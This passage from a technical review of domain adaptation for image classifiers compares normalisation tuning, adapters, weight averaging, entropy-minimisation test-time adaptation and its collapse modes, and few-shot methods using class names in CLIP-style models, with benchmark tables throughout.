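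The number of weights tuned does not fully explain the 1-shot results. Tuning only the batch-norm scales and shifts, which are less than 1% of the network's weights, lowered accuracy on PACS and average precision on VisDA, while tuning all the weights raised both. Zhang and colleagues made only ten passes through the support set, and a 1-shot set from PACS or VisDA fits in a single batch, so the weights received ten small updates, too few to move them far.

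LCCS's lead with ten shots comes from its classifier as well as from normalisation. With five or more shots, it replaces the source classifier with one that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. On VisDA, this raises the 10-shot result from 72.5% to 79.2%. Without the new classifier, LCCS would score lower than retraining the last layer alone.

### Layer normalisation and adapters

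Most current image models are transformers, which typically use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each input using that input's own features, so there are no stored averages to replace. A developer can still tune the scales and shifts that follow. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) tested this tuning with one or a few labelled images and with larger sets. The results depended on how well the labelled images represented the target domain.

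The paper measures this by dividing the shift from the source to the labelled target images by the shift from the source to the whole target domain. A ratio of 0.5 means the labelled images differ from the source only half as much as the whole target domain does, so tuning on them would probably correct too little of the shift.

Adapters keep the original weights fixed and add small trainable modules between or alongside the existing layers. A simple adapter changes a layer's output h to h + UVh. If h has 768 numbers, V can reduce them to 4 and U can expand them back to 768. The two matrices then have 6,144 weights in total, compared with 589,824 for a full 768 × 768 matrix. If U starts at zero, the model's outputs are unchanged before training. A developer can store a separate adapter for each camera or hospital and share the rest of the model.

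Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, report how several such methods affect classes that have no labelled examples. The methods adapt CLIP using labelled images from some of a dataset's classes, and the test then covers both those classes and the remaining ones. These are average accuracies over 11 datasets:

| Method | Classes with labels | Classes without labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
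| CLIP, unadapted | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| CoOp, which learns the wording of the text prompt as numbers | 82.7 | 63.2 |
| MMA, which adds adapters for images and text | 83.2 | 76.8 |

CoOp and MMA gain about the same on the labelled classes, but on the other classes CoOp loses 11 points while MMA gains 2.6. CoOp doesn't change CLIP's weights, so freezing them isn't enough to preserve what the model could do. These tests change the classes instead of the domain, so they don't show how the two methods would compare on images from a new camera or hospital.

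### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also fine-tune everything and then undo part of the change. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced this method as WiSE-FT. It averages each original weight with its fine-tuned value:

final weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

With α = 0 the model is unadapted, and with α = 1 it is fully fine-tuned. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when there is no better information. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, then tested it on ImageNet and on five shifted versions, which include sketches, sculptures and unusual viewpoints:

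| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, unadapted | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beats the two models it combines on both measures, partly because those two make different mistakes. In tests that tuned only the last layer, where averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs, the original model was more confident on shifted images and the tuned model was more confident on ordinary ImageNet images. The more confident model therefore tended to be the more reliable one.

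Averaging all the layers works here because the tuned network starts from the original one and stays close enough to it that linearly interpolating their weights also gives accurate models. This is less obviously safe because averaging two networks trained separately from scratch gives a model no better than chance.

Averaging also protects against a poor choice of settings. Two learning rates gave accuracies that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted images, which a developer with labels from only one domain wouldn't notice. As with LP-FT, though, averaging mostly helps with queries from other domains. On ImageNet itself, it added 0.6 points.

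### Tuning on a small number of source images

The main LP-FT and WiSE-FT results come from large tuning sets. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods with fewer images: as few as 1,000 from ImageNet, 1,370 from iWildCam and 3,000 from Camelyon17.

All of these labelled images come from source domains, and tuning uses no images from the test domain. For example, a model might train on 3,000 images from three hospitals and then classify tissue from a fourth. The benchmark therefore measures domain generalisation with a small training set. It can't show how well the same methods would use labelled images from the fourth hospital.

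Most methods helped on ImageNet, but results on Camelyon17 were less encouraging. The next table gives the results for DINO, a network pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet images. WiSE-FT needs a model that can already classify, so here it averages the network's weights after head-only training with its weights after LP-FT.

| Source images used for tuning | Baseline accuracy | LP-FT | WiSE-FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
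| 3,000 | 86.4 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| 15,000 | 83.9 | −4.4 | −2.3 |
| 30,000 | 82.7 | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| 302,436 | 81.8 | +8.6 | +10.1 |

Both methods raise accuracy with the full dataset and lower it with every smaller one. But the baseline is full fine-tuning in the last row and a new classifier on frozen features in the first three. That classifier did better with 3,000 images than full fine-tuning did with 302,436, so the methods had a harder baseline to beat in those rows. With another pre-trained network, MSN, both methods lowered accuracy only at 15,000 images.

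On iWildCam, LP-FT with DINO raised accuracy at new cameras by 4.6 to 6.4 points on the smaller sets. LP-FT with MSN also raised accuracy, but Singh and colleagues don't count this as improved robustness because the gain was no larger than one would expect from the model's higher accuracy at its training cameras. That test is stricter than the ecologist needs.

Only WiSE-FT with CLIP improved robustness on all three datasets at every size. On iWildCam, it reached 31.6% at new cameras with about 13,000 tuning images, compared with 23.9% for LP-FT. On Camelyon17, however, Singh and colleagues used α = 1, which means no weight averaging. Mean accuracy across the smaller tuning sets was 87.7% with α = 1 but 60.0% with α = 0.5. Unadapted CLIP scored 51.6% on this two-class task, barely better than guessing, so its weights were of little use.

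With α = 1, the method is full fine-tuning that starts from a head built from the class names. With 30,000 Camelyon17 images it scored 87.8%, even though that head was nearly useless before tuning. LP-FT, which trains a new head first, scored 71.0%. Accuracy before fine-tuning evidently does not fully predict which head is the best starting point.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies give more support to weight averaging than to head-first tuning (LP-FT). *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that LP-FT only delays feature distortion. In its experiments, once the second stage began, the features changed about as much as in full fine-tuning, enough to worsen test performance. The paper analyses an alternative that gives the inner layers a lower learning rate than the outer ones throughout training. Its theory covers only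 two-layer networks, so LP-FT may still work well in large ones.

Retraining only the last layer may also miss useful information in earlier layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the features at each depth of a frozen vision transformer with 86 million weights. The final layer's features worked well on data similar to the pre-training images, but intermediate layers became more useful as the shift grew. After full fine-tuning, the features improved steadily towards the final layers. Developers who want to keep a model frozen could therefore try fitting the classifier to a middle layer. The paper used the fine-tuned model's accuracy as a rough measure of how large each shift was, so some of the pattern could reflect how hard the datasets were.

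Weight averaging also helps some language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to models fine-tuned on reasoning problems. The averaged models were more likely to solve a competition problem in at least one of several attempts. These tests measured reasoning rather than adaptation to a new domain.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that CLIP's original and tuned weights can be too far apart for a simple combination to work reliably. When they used two existing methods, TIES and DARE, to merge CoOp's tuned model with the original, accuracy fell on the labelled classes and rose by less than 3 points on the others.

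MERGETUNE continues training from the tuned model. It penalises distance from the original CLIP weights and requires low error at points on the line between the old tuned weights and the new ones. Accuracy on the labelled classes fell from 82.7% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 63.2% to 74.0%, close to unadapted CLIP's 74.2%.

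## When does adaptation lower accuracy, and why are hard tasks hit first?

Adaptation lowers accuracy when a model learns from its own mistakes, or from labelled examples that misrepresent the queries. Hard tasks lose the most accuracy in some experiments but not in others. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, used entropy minimisation to adapt CLIP to noisy images, and accuracy fell from 44.7% to 24.0%. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, the same method raised accuracy on the hardest of 75 conditions from 27.1% to 67.0%, and lowered it only on easy ones. The results probably differ because the network in those 75 tests also received a batch-norm update. That update alone raised accuracy on the hardest condition to 63.7%, so most of the predictions the network then learned from were right.

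### Learning from the model's own predictions

Unlabelled adaptation needs a substitute for the missing labels, and many methods use the model's own predictions. In pseudo-labelling, the class that the model predicts for an image becomes that image's training label. Entropy minimisation is a softer version. For predicted class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With two classes, the entropy H of a prediction is 0.69 for a 50–50 split, 0.33 for 90–10 and 0.06 for 99–1. Lowering entropy therefore moves probability towards whichever class already has the higher probability, even if that class is wrong. Tent, the standard method, lowers entropy by adjusting only the scales and shifts in a network's normalisation layers.

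A two-class example shows how errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose a model gives each tissue image a score, where a positive score means "tumour" and a negative one means "normal". A feature z, which the model doesn't use yet, is +1 for every tumour image and −1 for every normal one, so a positive weight on z would help. Count a "tumour" prediction as +1 and a "normal" one as −1. One simple pseudo-labelling update sets the weight on z to the average of prediction × z. That product is +1 when the prediction is right and −1 when it is wrong, so:

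weight on z = share of right predictions − share of wrong predictions

At 80% accuracy the weight is 0.6, and every score moves 0.6 towards the correct class. At 40% the weight is −0.2, and every score moves 0.2 towards the wrong class. With ten images, one of which lies close to the boundary, the result might be:

| Starting accuracy | Weight on z | Image near the boundary | Accuracy after the update |
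| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | +0.6 | Wrong by 0.5, becomes right | 90% |
| 40% | −0.2 | Right by 0.1, becomes wrong | 30% |

If the model then recalculates the weight from its new predictions, it gets 0.8 in the top row and −0.4 in the bottom row. Each update makes the next one stronger in the direction the process started.

In entropy minimisation, an image's influence depends on how confident the model is in its prediction. In a two-class model, the gradient with respect to the score is zero for a 50–50 prediction, largest at about 82% confidence, and close to zero again near 100%. The accuracy of the moderately confident predictions therefore matters most.

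The 50% threshold in this example applies only to two classes. Suppose there are ten classes and the model labels 40% of cat images correctly. If it spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes, each wrong label gets less than 7% of the cat images, and "cat" is still the most common label. If it labels all the other cat images "dog", then "dog" is the most common label, at 60%. The same accuracy can therefore lead to a gain or a loss, depending on how the errors are spread across the classes.

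Even this account is too simple for a real network. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) used Tent to adapt a network to noisy ImageNet images after removing the 45% that it had classified correctly. Although the network's top prediction was wrong for every remaining image, Tent raised accuracy on separate test images by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when it used all the images. When they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten predictions, accuracy still rose by 7.9 points.

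Adjusting a normalisation layer changes the features of all images together, so it can help even when individual targets are wrong. Press and colleagues found that early updates gather test images into tighter groups that stay close to the training images. After many more updates, the groups drift away from the training images and accuracy falls. Tent also recalculates batch-norm averages, so part of the early gain may not depend on the predictions.

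### Collapse onto a few classes

Collapse is the extreme result of this feedback, in which the model assigns nearly every image to one class or a few. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, argue that the bias behind it exists before adaptation starts. They trained a network on tissue from one Camelyon17 hospital and adapted it to others, and ran a similar test with ImageNet-C. The table gives the share of images that belong to one class and the share that the model assigned to it:

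| Target and class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital 4, "normal" | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5, "normal" | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C at its strongest fog, "geyser" | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At Hospital 4, entropy minimisation removed most of a moderate bias. At Hospital 5, the model detected no tumours after adaptation. Before adaptation, it had labelled only 15% of the images "tumour", so it had detected at most 30% of the tumours and its accuracy was at most 65%.

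Nielen and colleagues explain the collapse by how images move in feature space. The shift moves many tumour images across the boundary to the "normal" side. Tent leaves the boundary where it is and pulls neighbouring images closer together, so the misplaced tumour images move deeper into the "normal" group and draw other ambiguous images with them. The next update then starts from a larger bias. In the fog example, they suggest that many images come to look like geysers.

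This failure can be almost invisible in an average. Tent raised the network's mean accuracy across all hospital pairs from 87.4% to 87.9%, even though accuracy fell to about 50% on a substantial fraction of the pairs.

Kang and Guo found a related process in CLIP. Noise makes CLIP's features for different images more alike. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine similarity between two images' features was 0.79, and with strong Gaussian noise it rose to 0.92. Features that all point in nearly the same direction tend to lie closest to the same class name. Kang and Guo prove that if every image in a batch has the same top class, that class's average probability satisfies:

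average probability ≥ exp(−average entropy)

If every image has the same top class, an average entropy of 0.5 guarantees that class an average probability of at least 61%, and an average entropy of 0.1 guarantees it at least 90%. Minimising entropy then moves all the probability to that class. The proof fits the end of a collapse better than its beginning, because CLIP still classifies many noisy images correctly before adaptation, so they can't all have the same top class.

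A model can also collapse when there is no shift to correct. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) gives an example with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and a classifier that already has the best boundary between them. Points in the overlap are ambiguous, so the entropy isn't zero. Moving the boundary far to one side makes every prediction confident, but it also assigns every point to the same class. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes another shortcut, in which the model lowers the entropy by scaling up all its scores, without changing any predictions.

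The feedback has more time to build up in long deployments. *RDumb++* (2026) describes Tent as prone to collapse on long streams of changing data. An earlier method, RDumb, resets the model to its saved weights at a fixed interval, typically 1,000 steps. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found no such decline over 256 batches that cycled through six corruptions. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when the noise returned 160 batches later. That stream was much shorter than RDumb's usual reset interval, so the result is weak evidence about months of use.

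### Small batches and unbalanced classes

A batch-norm update can lower accuracy when a batch contains only one class. Suppose a feature is 10 for tumour images and 0 for normal ones. In a balanced batch the average is 5, and subtracting it leaves +5 for tumour images and −5 for normal ones. In a batch of only tumour images the average is 10, and subtracting it leaves 0 for every image, so the feature no longer identifies them as tumours.

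If two classes are equally common and images arrive in random order, one in eight batches of four images will contain a single class, but only about one in two billion batches of 32 will. But real images often don't arrive in random order. A camera trap that shoots in bursts can fill a whole batch with photos of the same animal.

Nielen and colleagues avoided the batch-norm problem by using a network that normalises each image separately. With this network, Tent raised accuracy on ImageNet-C only slightly with ordinary batches, from 31.4% without adaptation to 32.2%. It lowered accuracy when the batches were uninformative, to 30.3% when images arrived sorted by class and 30.8% when they arrived one at a time.

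Methods that prevent collapse can be more sensitive to unbalanced batches than Tent is, because many of them push the model to use all the classes. Nielen and colleagues' own method, DSBR, gives less weight to images from the classes that the model predicts most often. It scored 48.8% with ordinary batches but 38.2% when images arrived sorted by class. Averaging the class frequencies over more batches raised its score on sorted images to 46.8%. ROID, an earlier method, scored 46.8% with ordinary batches, 2.7% with sorted images and 0.1% with single images, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The network also affects the result, as ROID scored 86.4% on sorted images with a transformer.

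Kang and Guo's method, CAMA, pulls the average prediction in each batch towards an estimate of the true class mix. On CIFAR-100-C, a batch of four images can't represent all 100 classes, so a strong pull makes the model fit the chance makeup of each batch. With batches of this size, CAMA at full strength scored 25.5%, about 10 points below unadapted CLIP. Kang and Guo therefore multiply the strength of the pull by B/(B + K − 1), where B is the number of images in the batch and K is the number of classes. With B = 4 and K = 100, this reduces the pull to about 4% of full strength, and accuracy rises to 46.5%.

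### Are hard conditions hit first?

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* tested one network on all 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions at five strengths, with 10,000 images in each of the 75 conditions. It tested Tent, the batch-norm update alone, and EATA, a version of Tent that skips unreliable images and limits how far the weights move.

| Method | Mean gain, points | Conditions below the unadapted model | Accuracy on the hardest condition |
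| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unadapted | – | – | 27.1% |
| Batch-norm update | 12.17 | 7 of 75 (9.3%) | 63.7% |
| Tent | 13.29 | 6 of 75 (8.0%) | 67.0% |
| EATA | 12.25 | 7 of 75 (9.3%) | 64.0% |

Adaptation lowered accuracy only on easy conditions, which contradicts the claim that hard tasks suffer most. Accuracy did not fall on the hardest condition, full-strength impulse noise, which replaces random pixels. The losses came on brightness changes at the three mildest strengths, and on mild fog, contrast changes and defocus blur. The unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate on these, so it had little to gain. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for Tent and 0.8 for the batch-norm update at the mildest brightness change.

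Kang and Guo found nearly the reverse pattern with CLIP. The next table gives Tent's gain on each family of CIFAR-10-C corruptions. The CLIP figures cover only the strongest corruptions, while the figures for the network in the 75-condition study are averages over all five strengths.

| Corruptions | CLIP, unadapted | CLIP, gain | Network in the 75-condition study, gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
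| Noise | 44.7% | −20.7 | +28.0 |
| Digital | 55.8% | +8.5 | +8.4 |
| Blur | 63.6% | +2.0 | +15.4 |
| Weather | 76.5% | +8.3 | +5.1 |

The batch-norm update probably explains much of the difference. In the 75-condition study, it accounted for 25.9 of the 28.0 points gained on noise, and entropy minimisation added about 2. This version of CLIP uses layer normalisation, so it gets no batch-norm update, and Tent had to start from CLIP's original errors. Kang and Guo tested two other versions of CLIP that do use batch normalisation, but kept their stored averages fixed. Tent collapsed on all 15 corruptions with both versions, and the smaller one's accuracy fell from 35.1% to 12.1%. These models also started with lower accuracy, so a cleaner test would run Tent on the same network with and without the update.

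Low starting accuracy alone is a poor predictor of collapse. Tent reduced the average accuracy of EVA-CLIP, another CLIP-style model, from 73.8% to 44.2% on the corruptions where it collapsed. MetaCLIP, which has the same architecture as the CLIP model in the table but different training data, never collapsed on CIFAR-10-C. Bohdal and colleagues found that entropy minimisation lowered worst-decile accuracy by 8.9 points, which fits the pattern in CLIP, but the 75-condition study shows that the pattern isn't general.

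A model that was weak before the shift also seems to adapt badly. Han, Park and colleagues (*When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, 2025) compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with three networks that learned their features without labels. They turned each of these networks into a classifier by averaging its features for every class. On clean images, the ordinary classifier was 83.6% accurate and the other three were between 60.0% and 65.9% accurate. Averaged over 15 corruptions, Tent gained 4.8 points with the ordinary classifier but only 1.9, 0.5 and −0.1 with the others. CoTTA, which uses pseudo-labels, gained 1.0 point with the ordinary classifier and lost 1.9 and 1.7 points with two of the others.

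CoTTA lowered the DINO network's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 14.3% to 1.8% but raised it on glass blur from 13.5% to 21.3%, even though the two started at similar accuracy. The network wasn't reset between corruptions, so earlier updates may have affected later results. Han and colleagues also found that, at the same level of entropy, networks trained without labels were wrong more often than those trained with labels, which makes their confidence a less reliable guide to whether they are correct.

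### What labels fix

Using correct labels prevents this feedback. In the two-class example, the average of true label × z is always +1, so the update helps whether the model starts at 40% or 80% accuracy. This fits Lee, Seo and colleagues' results on Terra Incognita, where one label per class helped a model that started below 30% accuracy. Labelled adaptation can still fail for other reasons.

A small support set may be unrepresentative. With two classes and one image per class, a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the classes has a 1 in 2 chance of separating the images perfectly. With five images per class, that chance falls to 1 in 512. A network with 2,048 such features would therefore have about 1,024 that separate the support images perfectly but don't help classify new ones, compared with about four when there are five images per class. This may be why tuning batch-norm scales and shifts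 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on PACS lowered accuracy with one label per class but raised it with ten. Full fine-tuning can also distort features that were already good if the queries come from a domain missing from the support set.

The support set may have the wrong class proportions. A classifier combines what an image looks like with how common each class was in training:

odds of ocelot = evidence from the image × (share of ocelots ÷ share of empty frames)

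Suppose a photograph's appearance is three times as likely for an ocelot as for an empty frame. If the two classes are equally common, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of an ocelot. If the support set has nine empty frames for every ocelot, the odds fall to 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, and the classifier predicts "empty". That is the right choice if ocelots are just as rare among the queries, but it lowers the score if they are common there or if the metric gives both classes equal weight.

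Jeon and colleagues attribute their losses at camera traps to this kind of imbalance and to changes over time. Some species don't appear at all in a given period, so the model has no labels for an animal that may arrive in the next one. Their measure is average accuracy per class, which makes errors on rare species costly. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy at all 20 of the sites they list. Dividing those sites by BioCLIP 2's accuracy before any adaptation gives:

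| Sites | Unadapted | Plain fine-tuning | Few added weights, corrected for imbalance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten easiest | 85.9% | 55.2% | 85.9% |
| Ten hardest | 65.8% | 51.3% | 78.5% |

Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 31 points at the easy sites and about 15 at the hard ones. The corrected method raised accuracy by almost 13 points at the hard sites but made no difference on average at the easy ones. It lowered accuracy at five sites, four of which were among the six easiest. Sorting sites by their unadapted scores exaggerates this contrast a little, because some sites probably ranked as easy partly by luck. Still, these results give no sign that labelled adaptation harms hard tasks first.

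When the features lack information that the target task needs, adaptation helps less. This does not lower accuracy by itself, but it leaves the classifier with only accidental patterns to fit.

### Distance between domains and difficulty of the task

A model can do badly because the target is unlike its training data or because the task is hard in itself. *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (Oh, Kim et al.) measures the two causes separately for eight targets.

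To measure similarity, they averaged the features of each class, then calculated the least total movement needed to shift the source averages onto the target averages. This is called the earth mover's distance, and a smaller distance means greater similarity. To measure difficulty, they trained a network on 20% of the target's own labelled data and tested it on five-class tasks from the rest. Lower accuracy means greater difficulty, and this measure does not depend on the source.

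The next table lists six of the targets. Its last two columns show accuracy with five labels per class, using features learned either from ImageNet or from unlabelled target images.

| Target | Similarity to ImageNet (1 = closest of 8) | Difficulty (1 = hardest of 8) | ImageNet features | Target features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places (scenes) | 1 | 6 | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| CUB (birds) | 2 | 3 | 83.9% | 47.4% |
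| Satellite images | 5 | 7 | 84.7% | 94.1% |
| Crop diseases | 6 | 8 | 92.8% | 97.5% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 2 | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 8 | 1 | 25.5% | 28.4% |

Crop diseases are far from ImageNet but are the easiest of the eight targets. Learning from target images removes the distance between domains, and it eliminated more than 60% of the errors on crop diseases and satellite images, but only 7% on skin lesions and 4% on X-rays. Distance therefore can't be the main reason for the low accuracy on X-rays, unless this kind of training works badly on them. This partly answers whether distance or difficulty lowers accuracy, which Guo and colleagues' benchmark left open because its most distant targets are also its most difficult.

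A weakness of the difficulty measure is that it may reflect the size of a dataset as well as how hard its classes are to tell apart. CUB ranks as the hardest of the four targets closest to ImageNet, yet ImageNet features score higher on it than on the other three. CUB has only about 12,000 images of 200 bird species, so 20% of it may be too little to train a good network.

This distinction helps explain why some hard conditions gain so much from adaptation. CIFAR-10-C images with impulse noise are hard only because of their distance from clean images, in which the same network easily recognises the same objects. A batch-norm update can remove much of that distance, but nothing comparable would make a chest X-ray easy to read. Oh and colleagues tested adaptation to new classes, so their results can't show whether adapting to a difficult target would make an existing classifier worse.

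### Conditions that predict a loss

Low starting accuracy preceded both the largest gain in the 75-condition study and some of the worst collapses in CLIP, so the table below leaves it out. The bias of the predictions and the quality of the support set are better indicators of whether adaptation will lower accuracy.

| Condition | Evidence | Type of adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions already favour one class far too often | At Hospital 5, Nielen and colleagues saw "normal" predictions rise from 85% to 100% | Unlabelled only |
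| The model was weak before the shift | CoTTA lost accuracy with two of Han and colleagues' three weaker classifiers | Unlabelled only |
| Batches are tiny or contain one class | ROID fell to 0.1% with single images | Unlabelled only |
| Updates continue for a long time without a reset | Accuracy rose and then fell in Press and colleagues' tests | Unlabelled only |
| One adapted model serves many domains | With 15 mixed corruptions, Tent lowered a transformer's accuracy from 39.8% to 33.1% in Nielen and colleagues' tests | Unlabelled; Kaifosh and Reardon found a labelled parallel when people used each other's personalised models |
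| The unadapted model is already accurate | All of Tent's losses in the 75-condition study, and most of those from Jeon and colleagues' corrected method | Both |
| The support set has too few examples for the weights that change | Zhang and colleagues' 1-shot losses on PACS and VisDA | Labelled |
| Class proportions or conditions change after labelling | Plain fine-tuning lost accuracy at all 20 of Jeon and colleagues' sites | Labelled |
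| Queries come from a domain outside the support set | Full fine-tuning made CLIP less accurate on shifted images in Wortsman and colleagues' tests | Labelled |

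## Do large pre-trained models and in-context learning follow the same pattern?

Large image models mostly follow the same pattern as smaller ones. On eleven image benchmarks, the first label per class raised accuracy more than any later doubling of the labels, and models that started out more accurate gained fewer points. Examples in a prompt have less predictable effects. They can add 27 points when a model has the right ability but doesn't use it, but they can also make accuracy lower than it is with no examples.

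### What a class name is worth

CLIP can classify images from class names alone because its image and text networks produce vectors in the same space, where an image's vector tends to lie close to its caption's. The text network produces a vector for each class from a phrase such as "a photo of a heron", and CLIP assigns the image to the class with the nearest text vector.

Labelled images provide a second estimate of where each class lies. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, combine the two estimates in much the same way as the random-effects model. They assume that each class has an unknown centre. Image vectors scatter around it with variance σ², and the name's vector t misses it by a random amount with variance τ². With n labelled images whose average vector is x̄, the best estimate is:

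centre = (n × x̄ + κ × t) / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ²

A class name therefore counts as κ extra labelled images. If κ is 4, the name has 80% of the weight with one labelled image, 50% with four and 20% with sixteen. The expected squared error is proportional to σ²/(n + κ), so the first image reduces it by a fraction 1/(κ + 1). This fraction falls as κ grows, from 20% for κ = 4 to 11% for κ = 8.

Bensaid and colleagues tried a range of κ values on validation images. The best value was 4 for CLIP, 8 for PE-Core (a newer model of the same type), and 1 for DINOv2 combined with a text component trained on only 12 million captions. These values are rough because the formula assumes errors of equal size in every direction, while the real gaps between names and images lie mostly along a few directions.

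### From 1 to 16 labels per class

Bensaid and colleagues propose TASP, a form of last-layer retraining that uses the class names in two ways. It treats each name as a weighted training example, and it adds a penalty that keeps the classifier close to the one built from names alone. The penalty weakens as the number of labelled images grows.

The next table gives average accuracy in percent over eleven datasets, including ImageNet and datasets of cars, aircraft, textures and satellite images. DINOv3 has no text network, so the last row shows last-layer retraining without names.

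| Features | Names only | 1-shot | 2-shot | 4-shot | 8-shot | 16-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 65.3 | 71.1 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| CLIP and DINOv3 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| PE-Core | 79.7 | 82.7 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| PE-Core-L (larger) | 83.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| DINOv3 | – | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 |

With CLIP, the first label per class adds 5.8 points and each later doubling of the labels adds 2.3 to 2.9. With PE-Core-L, the first label adds 3.3 points and each later doubling adds about 1. Neither curve levels off by 16 shots.

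CLIP gains 16.1 points from sixteen labels, about twice PE-Core-L's gain of 7.6. But the labels remove almost the same share of each model's errors, 46% for CLIP and 47% for PE-Core-L. This differs from the wristband study, where even the relative benefit of personal data shrank as the generic model improved.

The average combines datasets with very different gains. Going from one label per class to sixteen raised PE-Core-L's accuracy on aircraft from 70.3% to 82.3%, but left it at about 96% on pet breeds.

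Better features can reduce the number of labels needed here too. With DINOv3's features added, CLIP needed four labels per class to reach the accuracy it otherwise reached with sixteen. Adding them to PE-Core-L raised its 16-shot accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, DINOv3's training data may overlap with some of these datasets. Its developers collected training images by searching for ones similar to those in reference datasets they haven't listed, and they don't document removing benchmark images.

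#### Methods that forget the name

One labelled example per class can lower accuracy if a method gives the class names too little weight. Bensaid and colleagues ran eight other methods on the same PE-Core-L features. With one label per class, three of them scored below the 83.8% achieved with names alone, and the worst scored 68.9%. With four labels per class, all three scored above 87%. Retraining CLIP's last layer without the names gave 45.8% with one label per class and needed about four to overtake the unadapted model.

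The way the names enter the classifier matters much less. With one label per class, TASP scored 85.9% when it used names only as training examples, 87.2% when it used them only in the penalty, and 87.1% with both. Like weight averaging, the penalty keeps the adapted model close to the original.

Updating the image and text networks themselves also made little difference with PE-Core-L, the strongest model. Small adapters in both networks were 1.2 points more accurate than TASP at 1 shot, but the two methods tied at 16 shots. The adapters took 52 minutes per dataset to train, while TASP took seconds. On CLIP, whose features are weaker, the adapters were still 1.7 points ahead at 16 shots.

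These results depend little on extra labels used to choose settings. TASP uses the same settings for every dataset and number of shots, and choosing them with only as many validation images as training images changed each average by at most 0.3 points.

### Queries from outside the support domain

Bensaid and colleagues also trained TASP on 16 ordinary ImageNet images per class and tested it on four shifted versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection of photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers mislabeled, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

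| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, names only | 66.7 | 60.8 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 74.0 |
| CLIP, 16-shot | 72.1 | 64.1 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 75.0 |
| PE-Core-L, 16-shot | 84.7 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
| PE-Core-L and DINOv3, 16-shot | 84.8 | 77.8 | 69.7 | 86.2 | 93.3 |

The labels raise CLIP's accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet but by only 1.3 on average across the shifted sets. Most of the average gain comes from V2, the set most like ImageNet. Full fine-tuning did worse in Wortsman and colleagues' tests, where it lowered CLIP's accuracy on shifted images.

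Replacing CLIP with PE-Core-L raises average accuracy on the shifted sets by 24 points, far more than the labels do. Adding DINOv3 to CLIP improves accuracy on all four shifted sets, but adding it to PE-Core-L lowers accuracy on all four while slightly raising it on ImageNet. Someone who tested PE-Core-L with and without DINOv3 only in the support domain would therefore have chosen the worse model for these queries.

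### Images far from the pre-training data

Most of those eleven datasets contain ordinary photographs. Brahma and Biswas (2025), in *Multiple Stochastic Prompt Tuning for Few-shot Adaptation under Extreme Domain Shift*, adapted CLIP to the four targets in Guo and colleagues' benchmark. They had the model choose among all of a dataset's classes, whereas Guo and colleagues used five classes at a time.

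Their method, MIST, learns the wording of the text prompt as numbers, as CoOp does, and also adds learned numbers to the image network's input. Each class has two such prompts because its images may form separate groups. MIST learns a range of values for each prompt and samples from it, which discourages the model from memorising a few images. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Target | 1-shot | 2-shot | 4-shot | 8-shot | 16-shot |
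| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | 77.9 | 81.6 | 85.9 | 88.6 | 93.6 |
| Crop diseases | 50.3 | 69.6 | 79.7 | 87.5 | 91.7 |
| Skin lesions | 34.4 | 36.4 | 40.9 | 52.7 | 60.3 |
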